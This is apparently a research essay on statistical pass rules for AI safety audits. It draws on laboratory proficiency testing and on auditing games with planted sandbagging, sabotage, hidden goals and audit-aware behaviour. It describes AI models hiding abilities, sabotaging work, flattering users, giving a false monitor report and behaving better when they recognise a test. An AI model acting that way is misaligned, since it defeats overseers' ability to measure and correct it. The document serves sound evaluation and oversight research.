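The US laboratory limits were close to current practice across about 36,000 laboratories, so the typical result barely changes if one of them buys a better analyser or closes. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one company can change the typical result substantially. In the invented group of five, with failure rates of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 20 per cent, the middle value is 6 per cent. If the developer at 9 per cent improves to 2 per cent, the middle value falls to 3 per cent, and a threshold set there becomes twice as strict. If the best developer leaves the market instead, the middle value rises to 7.5 per cent and the threshold becomes looser, although the public needs as much protection as before.

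The group also changes quickly. CMS took three years to revise its limits, while complete attacks on the simulated network went from none in ten to six in ten between systems released two months apart. A safeguard that was good enough for the February system may be much too weak for the April one, even if it blocks the same share of requests, because each failure now gives an attacker more help. In the worked example, this corresponds to a higher chance of severe harm per successful attempt, which makes a threshold derived from harm stricter but doesn't change one based on current practice.

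A few companies can also influence the standard in a way that thousands of laboratories cannot. Each knows what the others publish and would save money if all of them stayed at 5 per cent, so they would not need an agreement to stay there. Anterola and colleagues expect companies with strict thresholds to come under pressure to match a competitor with weaker ones, and they propose common floors partly for this reason. Laboratories all measure the same substances in samples that an organiser has prepared, but developers often report results from private tests, so it isn't always clear that a 5 per cent failure rate means the same thing at two companies.

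### What uncertain estimates can decide

Supporters of practice-based thresholds can reply that a flawed measurement is better than a guess. An auditor can at least confirm that the best safeguards fail 5 per cent of the time. The tolerable rate of 1 per cent in the worked example could instead be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, and a company that failed an audit because of that figure would have good grounds to challenge it. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, so they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

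The uncertainty matters less when the estimate is far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a system with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in state laws on catastrophic risk. Their calculation assumes existing losses of $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $100 billion, the added harm would be nearly $14 billion, so their conclusion that unrestricted access is too risky would still hold. But their conclusion about access for vetted customers depends on which end of the range is used.

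The calculation has several weaknesses, all of which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Most of its other inputs are their own assumptions, and it leaves out the help the same system would give defenders. It also compares a yearly total, made up largely of phishing and other small crimes, with a legal definition that concerns a single incident. Even so, an estimate 68 times the limit leaves more room for error than one twice the limit.

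A regulator can combine the two approaches by using two limits, as UK safety law has done since the 1970s. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the company doesn't have to reduce the risk further. In between, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means taking further precautions unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

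With a tenfold uncertainty in either direction, the worked example would give an upper limit of 10 per cent and a lower limit of 0.1 per cent. A safeguard that fails 5 per cent of the time would fall between these limits and pass only if its developer could show that a lower failure rate was not reasonably achievable. A competitor's safeguard that fails 2 per cent of the time would be strong evidence that it was. Critics call the principle vague. In this example, the middle band covers a hundredfold range of failure rates, so for most systems the decision would still depend heavily on what other developers had achieved.

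## Turning the level into a pass rule

Suppose a regulator has decided that a safeguard may fail against no more than 1 per cent of attacks, as in the worked example above. An auditor can only estimate that rate by running some attacks and counting the failures. The regulator therefore has to choose how many attacks the auditor runs and how many failures the safeguard can have and still pass. Those two numbers determine how strict the 1 per cent limit is in practice.

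### Operating characteristic curves

Factories have the same problem when they inspect deliveries of parts. They use a sampling plan, which sets how many parts to inspect and how many of those can be defective before the delivery is rejected. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a plan with a sample of 52 parts and a limit of 3 defective ones. If 2 per cent of the parts in a large delivery are defective, the delivery passes about 98 per cent of the time. The chance falls to 74 per cent if 5 per cent are defective, and to 22 per cent if 10 per cent are.

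An operating characteristic curve plots this chance of passing against true performance. For a perfect test, the curve would be vertical at the required level, because everything better would pass and everything worse would fail. Real curves slope, so some bad deliveries pass and some good ones fail. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, notes that a sampling plan can serve both the customer, who wants bad deliveries rejected, and the supplier, who wants good ones accepted. In an audit, the public is like the customer and the developer is like the supplier. Allowing fewer failures only shifts the curve, but a larger sample makes it steeper, which reduces both kinds of error.

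### Four correct answers out of five

Each testing event for US laboratories has only five samples, and the pass mark is four correct answers. Under CMS's *Proficiency Testing Regulations Related to Analytes and Acceptable Performance* (2019), a laboratory's performance becomes "unsuccessful" if it fails two events in a row or two out of three. The table assumes that a laboratory is equally likely to miss each sample, that misses are independent, and that sanctions require two failed events out of three.

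| Share of samples the laboratory misses | Chance of failing an event | Chance of escaping sanctions over three events |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 8% | 98% |
| 20% | 26% | 83% |
| 30% | 47% | 54% |

A laboratory that misses one sample in five would probably get through a year without sanctions. Repeating the test helps to catch it, but only slowly. Over six events in two years, the same laboratory would still have a 63 per cent chance of never failing twice within three events.

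A good laboratory is unlikely to fail any one test under this rule, but laboratories are tested so often that some good ones will fail by bad luck. A laboratory that misses 2 per cent of samples and reports 20 substances has about a one in five chance of failing at least one event in a year. Sanctions require a second failure, so a single unlucky one does not trigger them.

CMS cautioned that real failures are not random. A laboratory can therefore fail more or fewer events than the table predicts. Suppose a bad calibration ruins all five of a laboratory's answers in one event out of 50. The laboratory misses 2 per cent of samples and fails 2 per cent of events, five times the figure in the table. If the same thing happens in one event out of five, the laboratory misses 20 per cent of samples and fails 20 per cent of events, which is fewer than the table predicts.

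A test this short also limits which pass marks are possible. With five samples, a laboratory can score only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. The rules used to require 90 per cent for identifying blood cells, so in practice a laboratory needed 100 per cent to pass. Another part of the same rules treated 80 per cent as satisfactory. CMS proposed to resolve the conflict by lowering the 90 per cent mark to 80 per cent.

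By contrast, CMS raised the pass mark for the antibody test before blood transfusions from 80 to 100 per cent. A laboratory that misses 20 per cent of samples now fails 67 per cent of events instead of 26 per cent, and its chance of escaping sanctions over three events falls from 83 to 25 per cent. But a laboratory that misses only 2 per cent of samples now fails nearly 10 per cent of events, about 25 times as many as before. That trade-off is reasonable if a missed antibody can kill someone and the main consequence of a false fail is an investigation of the laboratory, but it would be harder to defend for a cholesterol test.

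### The ten-slide cytology test

The test for people who examine Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer is twice as long and has a higher pass mark. Each examiner must take it every year and score 90 per cent, according to the *Summary Report* (2010) of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee, which advises the US government on laboratory rules. The initial test has ten slides and lasts two hours, and examiners have four chances to pass.

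Several commenters told CMS that ten slides might not be statistically valid and that a valid test would need 100. CMS had proposed 20 slides every two years. The table compares tests of 10, 20 and 100 slides, each with a pass mark of 90 per cent, and assumes that every slide counts equally.

| Share of slides the examiner misreads | Chance of passing with 10 slides | With 20 slides | With 100 slides |
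|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 74% | 68% | 58% |
| 20% | 38% | 21% | 0.6% |

The commenters were right that a ten-slide test distinguishes poorly between good and bad examiners, and doubling the number of slides helps only a little. Retakes make the test even more lenient. An examiner who misreads one slide in five would pass within four attempts about 85 per cent of the time, assuming each attempt were a new ten-slide test and the examiner learned nothing in between. That examiner would almost never pass the 100-slide test, but at the current pace that test would take 20 hours, and the commenters also objected to giving up four hours.

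Short tests also make the failure rate hard to interpret. In 2009, 3 per cent of cytotechnologists (the technicians who screen slides) failed the initial test. So did 12 per cent of the pathologists who worked without a cytotechnologist, down from 33 per cent in 2005. When one committee member asked whether 3 per cent was acceptable, another replied that it might be a statistical feature of the test rather than a sign of poor work. It could be, because if every examiner misread 2.8 per cent of slides, about 3 per cent would fail by bad luck. But the failure rate could also be 3 per cent if most examiners were nearly perfect and a few were dangerous.

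We can distinguish these cases by looking at repeat failures, but not from a single year's pass rate. If failure is bad luck, the people who fail one year are no more likely than anyone else to fail the next. CMS told the committee that it was following individuals' results over time and sometimes sending inspectors to check on those who failed repeatedly.

### A safeguard test with a 1 per cent limit

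An auditor can run thousands of automated attacks on an AI safeguard, so a regulator can usually require a longer test. If the safeguard fails against 1 per cent of attacks, the chance that it survives *n* independent attacks without a failure is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance first falls below 5 per cent at 299 attacks. If a safeguard survives 299 attacks, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent.

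Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how quickly this number grows as the limit falls. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 attacks without a failure, and a limit of 0.01 per cent takes 29,956. A limit of 10 per cent would take 29. In the worked example, a tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts moved the permitted failure rate to 0.1 or 10 per cent, which would make the audit about ten times longer or shorter.

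The 299-attack test often fails good safeguards. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, would have at least one failure, and so fail the test, about 78 per cent of the time. Even one with a rate of 0.1 per cent would fail the test 26 per cent of the time. A developer with a good safeguard could therefore fail repeatedly, and might reasonably conclude that the result was a matter of chance.

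The remedy is to run more attacks and allow some failures. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing under any plan in the table.

| Attacks | Failures allowed | False fails if the true rate is 0.5% | False fails if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 78% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 68% | 8% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 23% | Almost none |
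| 2,902 | 20 | 6% | Almost none |

For a safeguard with half the permitted failure rate, running about ten times as many attacks reduces the chance of a false fail from 78 to 6 per cent. If the safeguard has a tenth of the permitted failure rate, the 1,049-attack plan is enough to give the developer most of the benefit. Since false fails mainly hurt the developer, a regulator could set the maximum chance of a false pass and let the developer decide in advance how long a test to pay for.

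*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) shows how much a single failure can affect a flawless result. It tests whether a system can follow about 43,700 events through a very long text, and counts a text as a success only if the system reads every event correctly. With no errors on 299 texts, the proven success rate is just above 99 per cent. One failure would lower it to 98.4 per cent, so the paper also uses a follow-up sample of 473 texts, which is large enough to allow one failure.

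The 95 per cent is only a convention, and Kaur derives a stricter figure from the harm each error would do. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and considers the two equally likely at the outset. Release is then justified only if an acceptable system is at least 100 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce a result without failures. If acceptable means a failure rate of 0.5 per cent and unsafe means 1 per cent, this takes 915 attacks. But a system at 0.5 per cent would survive all 915 only about 1 per cent of the time, so a regulator has to consider how often an acceptable system would pass as well as how much a pass would prove.

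### Observed rates and confidence bounds

A simpler rule would compare the observed failure rate with the limit. With 299 attacks and a 1 per cent limit, this would allow two failures, an observed rate of 0.67 per cent. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1.5 per cent would pass about 17 per cent of the time, and one at exactly 1 per cent would pass 42 per cent.

A confidence bound accounts for luck. The usual exact method, Clopper-Pearson, finds the highest true failure rate that would still produce a result this good at least 5 per cent of the time. The safeguard passes if that upper bound is below the limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies such a rule to a system that helps people evaluate tenders. It reports an observed inconsistency rate of 2.8 per cent and concludes with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below its limit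 of 5 per cent. That conclusion depends on the number of cases. Eight failures in 286 cases, or 2.8 per cent, are just enough to support it, while three failures in 100 leave an upper bound of 7.6 per cent.

Regulators can also build the allowance into the pass mark. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires the estimated failure rate to be below the limit by at least half the width of the confidence interval. Measurement specialists call such a gap a guard band. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) sets one for a system intended for underground use by halving the error rate random guessing would produce, from 55.8 to 27.9 per cent. This gap is easy to explain, but unlike one based on the confidence interval, it doesn't shrink when the auditor collects more data.

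Some results support neither a pass nor a fail. Two failures in 299 attacks give a lower bound of about 0.1 per cent and an upper bound of about 2.1 per cent, so the true rate could easily be above or below 1 per cent. For rare harms the lower bound is often zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, which makes it hard to prove that a safeguard is too weak. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate "inconclusive" outcome for such cases. A cautious regulator would also withhold approval after an inconclusive result, but the developer would know that the audit had not shown its system to be bad.

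The same paper allows further testing after an inconclusive result only if the plan provided for it in advance or the statistical method permits repeated looks at the data. Suppose an auditor passes a safeguard after 299 attacks without a failure but, if there is exactly one failure, runs another 174 attacks and passes the safeguard if it survives them all. Each route to a pass meets the 95 per cent standard alone, but together they pass a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 per cent about 7.6 per cent of the time. Unlimited retakes are worse, since even five attempts at the 299-attack test would give this safeguard a 22 per cent chance of passing.

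A pass mark can also be finer than the test can measure. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) discloses this problem in one of its own checks, which uses a cut-off of 0.02 for a change in score. With 200 test items, the margin of error can be about 0.07, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 2,500 items.

### Test items that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that attacks are independent trials, but attacks in a test set seldom are. Suppose an auditor takes 30 tricks for getting round a safeguard and writes ten versions of each. If all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the 300 attacks amount to only 30 independent trials. If the safeguard withstood them all, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent.

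Usually the versions are similar without being interchangeable. Statisticians measure the similarity with an intraclass correlation (ρ), which is 0 if versions of the same trick are no more alike than any other attacks and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* versions of each trick:

- effective number of trials = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With ten versions, 300 attacks are equivalent to about 158 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about 55 if it is 0.5. Kaur warns that these figures are approximations and shouldn't replace the real count in the exact confidence calculation. That calculation needs a model of the dependence between attacks.

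Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to make school mathematics problems affects the variation in a model's score. The standard deviation between test sets was 2.7 percentage points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. The ordinary calculation gave 95 per cent intervals of about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates the intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

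The effect was much smaller for a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, because tasks from the same project had less in common. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A regulator could therefore set a minimum number of distinct tricks or sources as well as the number of attacks.

Qiu also found that widening the intervals, using a correlation estimated from other problems, brought their coverage back to between 93 and 98 per cent on the sets with few templates. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one. An AI regulator could build up such estimates from its first audits, though the loss varied considerably between systems in Qiu's study.

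The auditor also has to decide what the score describes. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is less certain because it depends on which questions ended up in the benchmark. NIST tested 22 leading models and found that some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. A regulator that wants to know how a safeguard will handle new attacks needs the interval for the wider population, though even this covers only attacks similar to those in the test.

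### Repeated attempts by a persistent user

A failure rate per attempt understates the risk from a persistent user, as the ten wordings in the previous section showed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on how researchers count successful attacks, calculates that a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes about 60 per cent over 90 independent attempts. If the regulator wants no more than 1 per cent of users to succeed within 90 attempts, the failure rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.011 per cent.

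Showing this would take nearly 27,000 single attempts without a failure. An auditor could instead simulate 299 users who each make 90 attempts, for almost the same total. Simulating users is the better test because real attempts aren't independent. If a safeguard always fails on 1 per cent of requests and never on the rest, repeating a request gains the attacker nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. An auditor can find out which case is closer to the truth only by letting the simulated users persist and adapt.

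Auditors then have to count trials correctly. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each based on the last answer, as one trial. An independent repetition would start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. According to Kaur, evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting every probe as a trial.

Published results often mix the two units. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 per cent of prompts, but anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

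Similar test items also cause more trouble here. Qiu's correction worked poorly when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76 per cent of the time. An audit of persistent users counts success in the same way, so an auditor should not assume that a correction for single attempts will work for it.

### A margin for what the test missed

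A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, not for an ability that the evaluator failed to draw out or an attack that nobody tried. Running more trials with the same weak method tightens the bound but doesn't correct for these gaps.

A safety margin can allow for this by setting the pass mark well inside the tolerable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice requires such a margin, but that developers' own frameworks often leave it out. Frameworks without one make no allowance for errors in the assessment, safeguards that work less well than expected, or unexpected changes in the source of the risk.

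The hacking test from the first section, with a ceiling of 20 tasks solved out of 100, shows how much a margin can matter. A regulator that looks only at the observed score would pass a system that solved 20. If the tasks are a random sample of the hacking problems that matter, requiring the 95 per cent upper confidence bound to stay within the ceiling would lower the highest passing score to 13. If the regulator also believes that evaluators draw out only half of what a system can do, the bound has to be below 10 per cent, and the highest passing score is 4.

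The same reasoning applies to safeguards. If real attackers are likely to succeed twice as often as the auditor's attacks, a tolerable failure rate of 1 per cent becomes 0.5 per cent in the test, and the number of attacks the safeguard must withstand without a failure rises from 299 to 598.

The factor of two is invented, and a developer could fairly question it. It also means that a short test can fail a system well below the ceiling of 20 per cent. Suppose a system solves 5 per cent of hacking tasks under the auditor's methods and would solve 10 per cent with better ones. On a 100-task test, it would score above 4 and fail about 56 per cent of the time. With 1,000 tasks and the same margin, it would almost always pass, provided the auditor could find that many suitable tasks.

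## Testing evaluators on cases with known answers

In that last example, the regulator had to guess that evaluators draw out only half of what a system can do. It could instead measure the share by extending the known-answer test from the first section to a batch of AI models, where the organiser has planted an ability or a flaw in some but not others. Researchers have run small versions of this test, called auditing games, since 2025.

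### How a round would work

Suppose a batch has 20 models. Six can do more than they show, six have a planted flaw (such as a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of work), and eight are ordinary. The evaluator spends as long on each model as it would on a client's system, then reports a score for each ability and a list of suspected flaws.

To grade an evaluator's measurement of an ability, the organiser needs a reference value. It can get one from a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used such models to test how well extra training recovers an ability without the password. If a model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks with the password and the acceptance limit is 20 per cent, the organiser would accept a report of 36 or more. It shouldn't automatically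 fail an evaluator that reports 60, since the evaluator may have elicited more of the ability than the password does.

To test how well an evaluator finds flaws, the organiser measures its detection rate, which is the share of flawed models it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary models it flags. An evaluator that flagged every model would have a perfect detection rate, so the batch has to include ordinary models.

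*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete pass rule of this kind for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities during a test. A model counted as sandbagging only if a password raised its score on at least one evaluation by 10 percentage points or more, and an ordinary model had to stay within 5 points of the model it was made from. To win, the testers had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and every ordinary model at most 50 per cent. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The evidence requirement is useful in a small test, because someone tossing a coin for each of five models would label them all correctly about 3 per cent of the time.

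### Who builds the cases, and how realistic they are

In the sandbagging game, a team of three or four people built the models and chose the evaluations to defeat the testers. A game that Anthropic ran in 2026 was much less adversarial. The company planted flaws in versions of its own model, did not train the models to hide them, and had one of its own researchers look for them. A regulator would probably want adversarial cases to see how an evaluator would cope with a dishonest developer, and friendlier ones to see whether the evaluator can find flaws at all. It would probably also want both kinds to come from an organiser with no stake in the result.

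The organiser also has to check its cases. US cytologists had a similar argument about the slides in their proficiency test. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, a statement endorsed by several professional societies, called for "stringently validated and continuously monitored slides" and for testing laboratories instead of individuals. AI regulators also have to choose between testing firms and testing individuals, because a firm's result may depend on one or two unusually good people who could leave.

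It is harder to be sure that a model has no flaws than that it has one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in an existing open model without removing the quirks it already had, so an auditor could report a genuine problem and still get the answer wrong. In the Anthropic game, one of the two supposedly harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report when acting as a monitor. Organisers could deal with this by giving credit for any flaw they can reproduce, whether or not they planted it.

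Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training the model further on examples of the behaviour or on documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small part of the model, while a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues similarly expect it to be easier to elicit hidden abilities from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals. But they also point out that a deliberately planted flaw could be harder to detect than an accidental one. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out, so the detection rate for planted flaws could be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones.

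The conversations must also be realistic, because a model that recognises an audit may behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it is to distinguish automated audits from real use. When they gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code, the audits' realism score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The models cheated on their tasks about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits.

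### Disguised tests and the right answer

In the published games, the auditors knew that they were looking for planted flaws. An auditor that expects a flaw will probably search harder and report flaws in more models than it would in an ordinary audit. US laboratories must handle test samples the same way as patients' specimens, but their staff still know which ones are tests. An AI regulator could go further and send an evaluator a flawed model under a real client's name. This would be expensive and need the client's cooperation. In the first phase of their game, the sandbagging testers spent an average of 32 person-hours on each of five models. A cheaper option is to warn evaluators that one or two of the year's audits will be disguised tests.

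The cases must also be new. Evaluators can practice on the models published by Taylor and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues, but those models are unsuitable for a graded test because they are public.

The organiser knows the right answer when it has planted a flaw, but not when it tests evaluators on an unmodified commercial system. For abilities, the highest result that somebody can reproduce is then a better reference value than the average of the evaluators' reports, which is what US laboratory programmes use with peer groups. Suppose five evaluators report that a system solves 8, 9, 9, 10 and 45 of 100 hacking tasks. The average is about 16, but if the organiser can reproduce the result of 45, the system can solve at least 45 and the other four evaluators have missed most of what it can do.

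### Recovering a hidden ability

Two of the five models in the sandbagging game were hiding an ability. A separate team of three or four testers began by studying the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring activity inside the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They caught one sandbagging model but missed the other, and they wrongly flagged all three ordinary models, some of which had harmless oddities that looked suspicious.

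In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from an evaluation restored each sandbagging model's full performance. The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That failure matters less in a capability audit, because a regulator needs to know what a system can do and can usually manage without knowing why it did badly at first. An evaluator that trained every model on one example and reported the higher score would have measured both sandbagging models correctly but still lost the game. A regulator should therefore grade evaluators separately on recovering abilities and on detecting concealment.

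*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* had already found that a few good demonstrations often sufficed, even if they covered only part of the subject. Rewarding good answers without demonstrations often worked too, but less reliably. Taylor and colleagues, however, found that training a model on tasks where it was not underperforming did not restore its ability elsewhere, so an evaluator may need correct examples of the dangerous task itself. The testers could use up to 16 examples written by a stronger model. An evaluator testing the world's strongest model has no stronger model to write them, and few people could or should write worked examples of how to make a weapon.

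Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured a detection rate, because they had only ten models, counting an easier trial game, and one team of testers. Their evaluations also had clear right answers, which real tests of dangerous abilities often lack.

### Finding a planted flaw

In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Few people have the skills to play such a game, and they can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built AI auditors, which can start afresh as often as needed (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025).

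On the same hidden goal, their automated investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to keep pursuing its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many copies raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both figures may overstate its ability, because the researchers also used this game to develop it. Another of their systems, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

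The auditors did much better when they knew what to look for. A third system was given a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. Checking for a known problem is evidently much easier than finding an unknown one, so an organiser has to decide how much to tell the evaluator.

*AuditBench* is the largest of these tests. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour when asked. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5 per cent of runs succeeded. The best additional tool, which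 used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent.

The results behind these averages varied widely between flaws. The basic auditor noticed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The training method also made a difference. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *AuditBench* has no clean models and allows ten guesses, so it can't measure how often the auditor would report a flaw in a harmless system.

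The Anthropic game did include two harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested them alongside three models trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. Using these transcripts, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits correctly identified all five models within two hours.

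Without the researcher, the automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The software had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged the scores of thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A regulator that tested only the software would have graded this evaluator far too low, but it might have missed how much the results depended on the researcher if it had tested only him.

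| Planted flaw | Auditor | Detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams | No clean models |
| Hidden goal | Automated, single runs | 13% of runs | No clean models |
| Hidden goal | Automated, pooled runs | 42% of attempts | No clean models |
| Ten behaviours | Automated, with human review | 7 of 10 | Not given |
| 14 behaviours (*AuditBench*) | Automated, chat only | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
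| 14 behaviours (*AuditBench*) | Automated, best tool | 58% of runs | No clean models |
| Sandbagging, first phase | One human team | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Open sabotage | Researcher and automated auditor | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Open sabotage | Automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 models | None reported |

The best result in the table, three flaws found out of three, is also one of the least certain. An auditor who detects only 37 per cent of flaws on average would get the same result about one time in 20.

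### Faults in the evaluator's own software

An evaluator can also get a wrong answer because its scoring software is faulty. Li and colleagues looked for such faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, run on two models. In one case, the software could read only 44 per cent of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. In another, a score of 99 per cent seemed to show excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotyped sentence. They also introduced a new fault while fixing an earlier one, and the results still looked plausible.

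None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark earned the audit's highest grade, but none could have, because two of the six checks were only proposals. The missing top grades are therefore weak evidence about the benchmarks, and the faults the audit found are more informative. An organiser could catch several of these faults with little effort by including a model whose correct score is obvious, such as one that always chooses the stereotype.

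Li and colleagues considered planting faults in the software to see which ones would distort the results, but decided against it because they would have had to know in advance which faults to plant. Known-answer tests of evaluators have the same limitation, since an organiser can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of.

### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose that, before the audit, a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw. The evaluator finds nothing. As with the false passes in the first section, the chance that remains depends on the evaluator's miss rate:

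- remaining chance = (prior chance × miss rate) ÷ (prior chance × miss rate + chance of no flaw × share of clean systems that it clears)

If the evaluator never raises a false alarm and has a detection rate of 40 per cent, the remaining chance is (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9), or about 6.3 per cent. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, it is about 0.6 per cent.

False alarms change the value of a clean report only slightly, unless they are very common. If both evaluators also flag 20 per cent of clean systems, the chance that a system with a clean report has a flaw is 7.7 per cent for the weaker evaluator and 0.7 per cent for the better one. But flags become much less reliable, and even for the better evaluator, only about 35 per cent of flagged systems would have a flaw. If an evaluator flags clean systems more often than flawed ones, as the sandbagging testers did in their first phase,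 a clean report should make the regulator more worried.

Repeating an audit may not make up for a weak evaluator, because the results from *AuditBench* suggest that an auditor finds some flaws nearly every time and others hardly ever. If an evaluator with a 40 per cent detection rate always finds four kinds of flaw in ten and never finds the other six, a second audit adds nothing, and a different evaluator with different methods would help more. If each audit instead had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding the flaw, six clean reports would be slightly better evidence than one from the 95 per cent evaluator.

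### Two pass thresholds for evaluators

A practice-based threshold could require evaluators to match the best *AuditBench* result, a detection rate of 58 per cent. A need-based threshold would require the detection rate that supports the claim the regulator wants to make. If the claim is that no more than 1 per cent of cleared systems have a serious flaw, that rate depends on how common such flaws are. The table again assumes no false alarms.

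| Chance of a flaw before the audit | Chance after a clean report, at 58% detection | Detection rate needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 51% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 91% |
| 30% | 15% | 98% |

If serious flaws are rare, evaluators as good as the best automated auditor on *AuditBench* would be good enough. If the prior probability of a serious flaw is 10 per cent, evaluators could pass the practice-based threshold even though their clean reports would be wrong more than four times as often as the claim allows. No test so far comes close to proving a detection rate of 91 per cent. To prove that with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator would have to find all of 32 planted flaws.

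The organiser's choice of cases can also make the same threshold easier or harder to meet. Suppose an evaluator finds 87 per cent of easy flaws and 22 per cent of hard ones. It would score about 55 per cent on a batch with equal numbers of each, and fail at a pass mark of 58. If nine-tenths of the flaws were easy, it would score about 80 per cent and pass. A regulator could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of flaw, which would also show clients what an evaluator tends to miss.

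### Whether these tests support developers' claims

Developers already rely on audits when they describe their systems as safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the report cites Anthropic's audits of new models as evidence. Anthropic published its blind test of those audits three months after the report.

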